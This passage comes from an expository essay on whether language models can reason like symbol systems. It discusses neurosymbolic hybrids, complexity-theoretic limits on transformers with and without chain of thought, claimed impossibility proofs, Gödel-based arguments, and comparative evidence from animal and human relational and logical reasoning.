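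In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) gives symbols a bigger role while agreeing that machines can learn them. He points out that the only AI systems able to reason across many subjects were trained extensively on natural language, which is itself a symbol system. He explains this by compression. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Text keeps the facts people care about and leaves out most other detail, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider when predicting what comes next.

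If Rothschild is right, LeCun's plan to train AI mainly on video will be harder to carry out than he hopes. But the evidence is only suggestive. A fair comparison would need a system without language that had been trained for general reasoning as extensively as language models have.

### Marcus's case for hybrids

Marcus now says that events have proved him right about neurosymbolic AI, which adds explicit rules to networks to handle whatever has to be exact. His example in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* is Claude Code, an Anthropic tool with which Claude models write and run software. In April 2026 he drew on leaked source code, which included a central file of 3,167 lines. The file consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

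The leak shows that Anthropic relies on conventional code for part of the product, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that code. To find out, someone would have to run an older model in the same software and the newer model in much simpler software.

Claude Code is also a different kind of hybrid from the one Browning and LeCun opposed, in which all of a system's reasoning would have to pass through a hand-built module. In a coding tool, the network chooses what to write and which commands to run, and the surrounding program carries them out. A person using a pocket calculator divides the work in the same way, deciding what to calculate and leaving the arithmetic to the device. Browning and LeCun could accept that such tools are useful without changing their minds about how reasoning works.

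Formal mathematics gives Marcus a stronger example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses how much the two relied on Lean, a symbolic system that checks proofs, and on mathlib, its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. The proof is 250,000 pages long, so no person could check it by hand.

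Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, however. Lean can fill in some small steps automatically, but Alpöge and Claude still had to find the overall argument. It also matters when a model uses the checker. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had written each proof in one go or had gone back and forth with Lean. If the model wrote a proof in one go, the network did the reasoning and Lean only confirmed it, whereas if it used Lean's error messages to correct itself, the symbolic part contributed to the search.

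Marcus still expects less progress where no program can verify an answer, and he doesn't think adding symbols is enough. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he reports that a hybrid system did better than a pure neural network at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and used nearly 100 times less energy. But its designers had built it for that task, and Marcus would like a general system that can work out for itself which rules a situation needs. That ability is close to the general reasoning in dispute, and calling a system neurosymbolic doesn't explain how to achieve it.

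### A network that writes Python

*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) defends symbols with an argument about computer code. When neural networks became good at translating and writing, some researchers took this as evidence that human language doesn't depend on grammatical rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these networks, called machine translation "the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI".

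Veres answers that a network's success at a task without built-in rules does not show that the task has no underlying symbolic rules. The proof is by contradiction. If success did show this, then networks' success at writing programs in languages like Python would show that no symbolic rules underlie Python. But Python has a written grammar that determines what counts as legal code.

Programming languages and human languages can be described with similar grammars. John Backus, working at IBM, developed a notation for the grammars of programming languages that was inspired by Noam Chomsky's work on human grammar. Both kinds of grammar consist of rules for replacing a category with a sequence. One of Chomsky's early rules replaces "sentence" with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A programming grammar may replace "statement" with "if", an expression, "then", and another statement. Because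 "statement" appears in its own replacement, a programmer can put one if-statement inside another to any depth.

Veres's argument succeeds against Hinton's inference, because a network's fluent English doesn't show that English speakers have no grammar in their heads. Veres therefore wants to rename language models "corpus models", meaning models of a body of text. But his argument doesn't show that the network lacks a grammar, because the network may have learned one.

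Here Veres relies on a distinction from Steven Pinker and Alan Prince. In implementational connectionism, a network's parts and steps correspond to those of a symbol system, so the network is carrying out the system's rules. Veres gives the example of networks that learned to recognize strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Some of their units acted as counters, which a programmer would also have used. In eliminative connectionism, the network has no such correspondence to a symbol system, and describing it with rules is only a convenient approximation.

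The difference would show up in simple logic. A symbol system can infer P from "P and Q" whatever P and Q stand for, because the rule depends only on the form of the expression. An eliminative network makes the inference because it learned to associate "P and Q" with P, so it may fail when P and Q are long and unfamiliar.

Veres thinks language models are eliminative, but his reasons are weak. One is that networks treat "Tuesday" and "Thursday" alike because their vectors (lists of numbers) are similar, not because of an explicit rule about weekdays. That describes how the network stores words but doesn't show what it does with them.

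Veres also cites a proof that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. The proof gives "I" a different vector in "I am happy" and in "I am Bob", which he says directly contradicts compositionality. But a proof that one method works doesn't show that trained models use it. And as Chalmers argued, changing a word's vector according to its context is one way a network can keep track of sentence structure.

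A model's output can still rule out some mechanisms. With 10 variable names and 4 arithmetic operators, there are 10¹² × 4¹¹, or about 4 × 10¹⁸, different expressions containing 12 variables. Models train on trillions of tokens, so one that reliably writes correct expressions of this length can't have memorized them all. The output alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned a grammar or a very good statistical approximation to one. Researchers can look inside the model for more direct evidence.

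Veres also has an example that seems to show an actual limit. In February 2018 a proposal for Python introduced the ":=" operator, which lets a programmer store a value in the middle of an expression:

`if (n := len(a)) > 10:`

This line stores the length of the list `a` under the name `n` and checks whether it is more than 10. No code from before 2018 contains a line like this, so a model trained on older code has no evidence that it is legal. A programmer can check the new grammar and see that the line is legal, but that the same line with "=" instead of ":=" is not. A model that learned from students' code might copy that mistake.

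The example is less damaging than it looks, because it shows that neither people nor machines can know an arbitrary convention before someone tells them about it. The official Python 3.7 interpreter is a textbook symbol system, and it rejects the line too, because it was released before the change took effect. A programmer who hasn't seen the new grammar has the same problem as the model.

A fair test would give the model the new grammar as well, and ask it for programs that use the new rule in many unfamiliar combinations. Veres accepts that a powerful model might learn the operator from a few examples. Applying a rule directly from its written definition would be better evidence, and invented languages would make the test harder, since the model couldn't have seen them in training.

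Veres draws a much larger conclusion, that deep learning won't lead to AGI. To support it, he would have to show that general intelligence needs a symbol system and that networks can't learn one. But he accepts that artificial networks can carry out symbolic computations, and says only that present ones are nowhere near doing it well enough. Only experiments can settle that claim, because it is about what training achieves.

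### The problem and the method

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers inferred symbols in the human mind from people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an endless variety of sentences, and learn from little data. If neural networks can do these things too, then these abilities are no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols.

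Networks now do fairly well by the standards researchers apply to people. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced new sentences that were generally grammatical, and about 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data.

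Griffiths and colleagues want critics to excuse the same failings in neural networks as in people. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory for this, since people easily understand a long chain like "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Some of the networks' failures on long inputs may have a similar explanation. Knowledge about the world also interferes with logic in both people and language models. Someone may accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow.

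The paper proposes ending the dispute with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation. At the computational level, a scientist describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, the scientist describes the steps and representations the system uses, and at the implementation level, its physical parts. For example, arithmetic describes the problem 48 + 27 and its answer, 75, without showing which method a person used. One person may carry the 1, while another adds 50 to 27 and takes away 2.

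Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbol systems likewise describe the problems that minds solve, while something more like a neural network solves them, and only approximately. This makes sense of Veres's example of Python, whose grammar defines what code is legal but not how a programmer or a model writes it. Programmers don't usually consult the grammar either, and many learn by copying examples.

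The proposal is more convincing for logic and code, where people have agreed on the rules, than for natural language, where linguists still dispute what the grammar is. Even if the proposal is correct, Fodor and Pylyshyn could still be right about the method. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks might implement symbol systems internally, though they expect something between that and no symbols at all.

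They also concede that networks fall short of people in several ways. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person learns from an estimated 10 to 100 million, and models trained on a human amount produce much less impressive language. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Image generators still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, as DALL-E did with the pink beagle.

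Their most awkward concession is that networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbol systems, including natural language, mathematics and code. Developers also use symbolic checkers to reward correct reasoning. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the networks have copied a structure that human minds put into the data. Children also learn language and algebra from other people, but at some point people had to invent them.

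A network that developed its own system of reusable symbols without learning from language or code would be a good answer to this. Researchers have trained networks on first-person video, which is closer to what a child experiences, but these networks don't yet have strong symbolic abilities.

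## What can be proved about such systems

Some theorems limit what networks can do, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought does not. These theorems come from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires. Such a theorem can cover every possible setting of a model's parameters, including those of models that nobody has built yet. But it depends on exact assumptions, which people on both sides of the debate tend to leave out.

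### What a model can do in one pass

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all the tokens in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, and a small network then processes each token's list separately. One pass through all the layers produces one new token.

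Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that a certain kind of shallow circuit can solve. Each gate in the circuit receives many yes-or-no signals, counts the yeses, and outputs "yes" if the count reaches a set threshold. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. The circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. The circuit can therefore do many operations in parallel, but only a fixed number one after another.

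Circuits like this can multiply long numbers and sort lists, so the class isn't trivial. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the joined circuit has a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or a small multiple of 20 bits for a million tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later showed that the limit holds even at precision far higher than is practical.

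Neither more training data nor more parameters in each layer can take a model out of this class. Developers can train transformers on so much text because the layers process tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also keeps transformers in the class, and that any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits. They add that the limits might help a model learn by narrowing down the solutions it can find.

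### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row with a ball under A. A model gets a long list of swaps, such as "positions 1 and 2", and has to say where the ball ends up.

Following the ball swap by swap takes as many consecutive steps as there are swaps, which is too many for a model that has to answer in one pass. The model could instead combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. Because the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough sequence. Complexity theorists expect that no method can track the ball among five cups in a fixed number of rounds. Such a method exists for four cups or fewer, which is why the standard example uses five.

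In practice, this limit would matter only for very long inputs. If each round takes a few layers, a network with 100 layers could in principle follow millions of swaps in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply only to large enough inputs, so their theorem doesn't explain why a big model might lose track of the ball after 50 swaps. Trained networks do fail much earlier. In experiments on this kind of task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

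The task is easy for a model that can write down the arrangement after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Cups afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 4 | C E D B A |

The ball is under A, so it ends up in position 5. To write each line, the model needs only the line before and the next swap. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every step, however long the list of swaps is.

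Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can do any task of this kind, in which each new symbol moves a system from one of a finite number of states to another, using about one written step per symbol. The hard part is finding the right place in the list of symbols. In their construction, the model counts the states it has already written and uses attention to look up the symbol with the matching number.

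### What more writing adds

The power of a transformer depends on how much it may write before answering. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, bring together the main results, for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task like the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
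| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. When n is 1,000, n³ is a billion, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Computer scientists call the class of problems solvable in polynomial time P, and use it as a rough definition of the problems that computers can solve in practice.

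Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result about P in two parts. They first showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read a square of the tape, the model adds up the moves to find the machine's position, then looks back for the last symbol written there. They then showed that an ordinary computer can do all of the model's arithmetic in polynomial time, so the model can't solve anything outside P.

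These results describe idealized models. The 2023 construction uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered network. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that covers the usual form of attention, but it assumes the model can write without limit. Real models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation.

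Even so, a skeptic can't use the TC⁰ limit against reasoning models. Merrill and Sabharwal state in their 2022 paper that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, as models do in a chain of thought. The limit is relevant to the claim that pretraining alone is enough, but only if the model has to answer immediately, since a base model can also write out steps.

Inefficiency may be a better argument for skeptics. The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* imagines a world in which companies spend billions on machines that sort lists by inserting one item at a time. Skeptics there keep naming a length of list that the machines will never sort, and keep being wrong, because the method works for any length. But it takes roughly N² steps to sort N items, while better methods take about N log N, which makes them about 30 million times faster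 for a billion items. Language models might likewise be able to do any given task in principle but be too inefficient to reach general intelligence on an affordable budget. No theorem settles whether they are too inefficient, because that depends on how quickly real models improve with resources.

### Which limits nobody has proved

Most of the claims about what one pass can't do depend on unproved assumptions. The claim about the cups assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, in which cup-tracking is one of the hardest problems. The claim that one pass can't solve large systems of linear equations assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Nearly all experts believe both assumptions, but nobody had proved either by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. Proving the first assumption would also prove the second, because P contains NC¹.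 If TC⁰ equals P, a wide enough transformer could in principle solve in one pass any problem that a transformer could solve with a polynomial number of written steps.

Two results don't need this assumption. If the network's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do in real models, one pass can compute only what a weaker class of circuits, those without counting gates, can compute. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits can't take a majority vote over a long input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that written steps let such networks solve problems they can't solve in one pass.

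The other result concerns the permanent of a grid of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for every possible choice. For example, the permanent of a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that calculating the permanent is outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰, and later work showed that one pass of a transformer falls within that version.

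### What training finds

If no setting of the parameters solves a problem, no training method can produce a model that solves it. Even if some setting does solve it, training may never find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can use written steps to solve every problem in P, but they leave open whether it can learn to do so. They suggest that reinforcement learning might help.

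Finding the parameters can be very hard even for a tiny network. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden units and one output unit. Given a set of labelled examples, deciding whether any such network classifies all of them correctly is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and finding one for this problem would also provide one for thousands of other hard problems. But the theorem is about the worst possible set of examples. Developers routinely train far larger networks on data that is much easier to learn from, and they can use more units than the task needs. The theorem shows that training can fail when a solution exists, but not how often that happens with real data.

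### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each piece of data pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. For every situation there is a set B_s of behaviours that people might show, out of a larger set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia has to find a program A, no bigger than some limit, for which

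Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of success for a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n, the size of the situation. If people might show 2 of 10 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia's program has to succeed only 20.0001% of the time. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

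The proof relies on another problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The problem provides examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and guarantees that either a small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would point to the second. Her method would then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

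*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap between the theorem's informal description and its proof. In the description, the data come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy points out that a method could work on human data and fail on Hirahara's, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

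Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things networks can already do. The mathematics would be the same if the data were photographs and their labels, so the theorem would imply that no network can learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection. Networks have done this since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

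Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be even harder than Ingenia's, because her data are perfect and her target is so low. But her method must work for any source of data, and that added difficulty may outweigh these advantages. Language models also predict a person's next word far more often than a random choice would, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems can't match human behaviour better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the theorem is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but they would still have to show that it grows this way for human behaviour.

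Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that no method can learn. For example, people can follow pen-and-paper procedures that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. But the data might include the written working, which would make the rule easier to learn, just as writing down each arrangement does for the cups. The repair would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to rule out learning methods that happen to suit that behaviour.

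*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a simpler result that supports Guerzhoy's point. If a critic can choose how often each task comes up, a system's guaranteed average score equals its score on its worst task. For example, a system that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks is guaranteed an average of only 0.1, because the critic can choose the third task every time. Anyone who claims that a system is generally intelligent, or that no system could be, therefore has to specify the range of tasks the claim covers.

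*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then the appearance of people on Earth was an astronomically unlikely accident. This argument works well against the view that producing minds with human-level language is intractable by any route. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't produce minds by studying samples of human behaviour.

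Guerzhoy hasn't proved that human intelligence is learnable, and doesn't claim to have. Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to imitating people, and a machine might reason well about mathematics or physics without behaving much like a person.

### Gödel's theorem

An older argument aims to show that no machine can match human reasoning. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

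Gödel showed that for any consistent system F that can do basic arithmetic, we can construct a statement G about whole numbers that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. F therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in 1961 to argue that the mind isn't a machine. A machine, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), must be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". He concluded that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a truth that the machine can't produce but a person can see. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is the system F, and that she can see that F proves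 only truths. She can then see that G is true, but F can't prove G, so her reasoning isn't F. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose thinks the mind may well carry out some kind of computation, but one that no Turing machine could perform.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the standard reply in 1960. The person has shown only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy when F is a textbook system, but Lucas's argument requires that she can also know it when F is a complete description of her own reasoning. Such a description would be enormously complicated, and she has no proof that it is free of contradictions. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they were inconsistent.

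The mathematician's reasoning could therefore be F without leading to Penrose's contradiction, as long as she can't know both that it is F and that F proves only truths. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and this doesn't show that other people's minds are more powerful than his.

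A program can also do what Lucas does. Given a formal system, it can construct the system's G, add it as a new axiom, and repeat this with the larger system. The argument applies especially poorly to language models, because they often contradict themselves and Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems.

First-order logic is complete, meaning that its rules can prove every statement that is true whatever its terms refer to. Gödel's theorem also implies that no set of rules a program can check does the same for higher-order logic. In higher-order logic, the principle of induction can cover every property, and a short list of axioms then describes the whole numbers so exactly that nothing with a different structure fits. A statement S about whole numbers is therefore true exactly when "if these axioms hold, then S" is a truth of higher-order logic. A complete set of rules would let a program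 list every truth of arithmetic, and Gödel showed that no program can do this. Logicians can restore completeness by letting "every property" mean only some properties, but the axioms then no longer describe the whole numbers exactly.

Gödel's theorem limits a person in the same way as a machine whenever the person relies on proofs that others can check step by step. People would escape the limit only if they could reliably recognize higher-order truths that no program could list. The theorem doesn't show that people have this ability, so Lucas and Penrose would need to show it some other way. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from reasoning about rules and relations. Seeing that "taller than" and "ancestor of" follow the same pattern doesn't require a complete logic, and mathematicians prove new theorems in incomplete systems all the time.

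## What people can do and how much experience they need

Nobody has proved what a machine would need in order to reason like a person, so researchers mostly compare machines with people directly. This comparison requires an accurate picture of human reasoning, which is less logical than many critics of language models assume.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in more than degree, contrary to what Darwin thought. They accept that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as whether two shapes look alike, but they think only people compare relations by their structure. For example, a young child can see that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its kennel. In their view, this ability brings human minds closer than any other animal's to a physical symbol system in Newell and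 Simon's sense.

The psychologist David Premack devised the standard test of this ability, called relational match-to-sample. The subject sees a pair of shapes and then chooses between two other pairs. If the first pair is AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD. If it is EF, the right choice is GH rather than JJ. The right choice shares no shape with the first pair, so matching individual shapes doesn't help.

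Penn and colleagues don't think passing this test proves much. An animal could judge how varied each display looks and choose the one with a similar amount of variety, without any general concept of sameness. Researchers measure this variety as entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of the items are of kind i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, which is 0 when all the items are alike, 1 for two different items and 4 for 16 different items.

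In a 2001 experiment that Penn and colleagues cite, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons by whether the icons were all the same or all different. When the researchers cut the sample display to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons differed. Animals that relied on variety would show this pattern. Measured as entropy, identical icons have 0 bits of variety, two different icons have 1 bit, and 16 different icons have 4, so two different icons are much harder to tell from identical ones than 16 different icons are.

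The best evidence for analogy in an animal came from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 researchers reported that she could judge whether a padlock is related to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests with geometric shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, though people see these changes as different. Nobody has replicated her success with everyday objects.

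Penn and colleagues add that most real analogies require more than Premack's test does, because they involve relations whose members play different roles, as John and Mary do in "John loves Mary". In Premack's test, two shapes that are "the same" play the same role in that relation.

### Objections from animal research

Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested the entropy explanation directly. Eight baboons and eight people matched displays of four shapes to either an all-same display (0 bits) or an all-different one (2 bits). The researchers then added mixed samples. AAAB has 0.81 bits, so a subject matching by entropy should usually choose the all-same display. Both species more often chose the all-different one, and they did the same for AABB, which is exactly halfway at 1 bit. Across the five kinds of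 display, the two species' choices correlated at 0.998.

This is good evidence against the entropy explanation, at least for these baboons, all of which could already do the test with pairs. Fagot and Thompson found in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* that only 6 of 29 baboons learned this test. The baboons might also have been following a simple visual rule, such as checking whether everything in the display looks alike, and the experiment didn't test relations like "loves".

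Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they first had the kinds of experience that prepare children for it. *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015), which he co-authored, reports tests of two hooded crows that had learned only to match things by colour, shape or number. Each test session included 12 trials on which only the relation matched. On these trials, the researchers gave the crows food whichever card they chose, so as not to teach them the answer. In the first sessions with size, shape and colour, the crows got 56 of these 72 trials right (78%). The researchers call this analogical reasoning, but warn that crows may not process relations as people do.

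The crows did get some relevant training, as Kroupin and Carey point out in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample…* (2021). In the other 36 trials of each session, the crows were rewarded for matching AA with AA rather than BC, and those pairs share a relation as well as the same objects. But the crows did well from the start, so they needed very little of this training. Some primates have had up to 60,000 trials with feedback, and only a minority of them learned to handle new shapes.

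Kroupin and Carey also describe an experiment with four-year-olds, who in their studies usually fail Premack's test. After just eight practice trials of matching cards by number or size, the children scored above chance. The practice didn't involve "same" or "different" pairs, so the children must already have had those concepts without thinking to use them. A machine could likewise fail a test because it tries another approach first, even though it is able to do the task.

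In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different* (Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, 2026), four-year-olds did pass without any practice or feedback. Those who explained their choices with relational words such as "same" did better than those who didn't. This fits Gentner and Christie's (2008) view that human relational ability comes from an inborn capacity and from language and other symbol systems, each strengthening the other. The result doesn't prove that the words help, because children who understand a relation may simply be more likely to talk about it. If the words do help, text may contain much of what makes people good at relations, which would be a promising sign for language models.

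### Human mistakes in logic

People only approximate the ability that Penn and colleagues describe. In a study cited by *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, adults scored 80–90% on questions about relations such as same and different or before and after, but only about 65% on analogies. People also struggle to follow nested sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". They can work them out on paper by pairing nouns with verbs from the middle outwards, which supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that the difficulty comes from limited memory.

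Believable conclusions also mislead people, as in the argument about roses, and people can judge an argument differently when only its content changes. Many people accept this argument: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Far fewer accept it when "write essays" becomes "are professors", although both arguments have the same invalid form. In a 1983 study, people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

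In another classic puzzle, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They have to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose the 3, which can't break it. Even mathematicians get this puzzle right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

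Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave problems of these kinds to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and filled each logical form with believable, unbelievable or nonsense content. People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed (p ≤ 0.01 in every case). Arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even within the same condition (p < 0.001). On much easier problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no significant effect on the accuracy of people or models.

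This supports Griffiths and colleagues' view that critics should excuse in networks the failings they excuse in people. But similar mistakes don't show that people and models reason in the same way, because the models may have picked up the bias from arguments that people wrote.

Later models differ greatly in how strongly they show the bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for weaker ones.

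The large gaps are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the other 78. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. The small gaps are more informative, since some of the best models scored perfectly on validity.

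Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote steps that seemed logical but led to whatever conclusion was plausible. Still, the best models' results show that training on human text doesn't make the bias permanent.

### Language and thought in the brain

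If people don't reason in language, a system trained on text may be learning from the wrong material. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, makes a version of this argument in *Language Is Not All You Need*. Tenenbaum distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is implicit knowledge of a language's rules, from functional competence, which combines language with other abilities such as logic and understanding causes or other people.

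Brain imaging suggests that the language system is distinct from the systems that do other kinds of thinking, although it interacts with them. The notes to *Language Is Not All You Need* mention a possible "physics network" in frontal and parietal regions that also help plan actions. Even a small model like GPT-2 can predict activity in the brain's language areas and how much a surprising word slows a reader down, but such models do far worse at functional tasks. Tenenbaum concludes that language models are useful models of language processing but not of thought as a whole. He adds that babies and mice make sense of the physical world without language.

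This is a good reason not to treat fluent writing as evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't show that a network trained on text can't reason. People use their whole brains when they write, so text records the results of logic, planning and physical intuition as well as grammar. Training a model to predict text rewards it for reproducing any of these, and nothing limits the model to what the brain's language system does.

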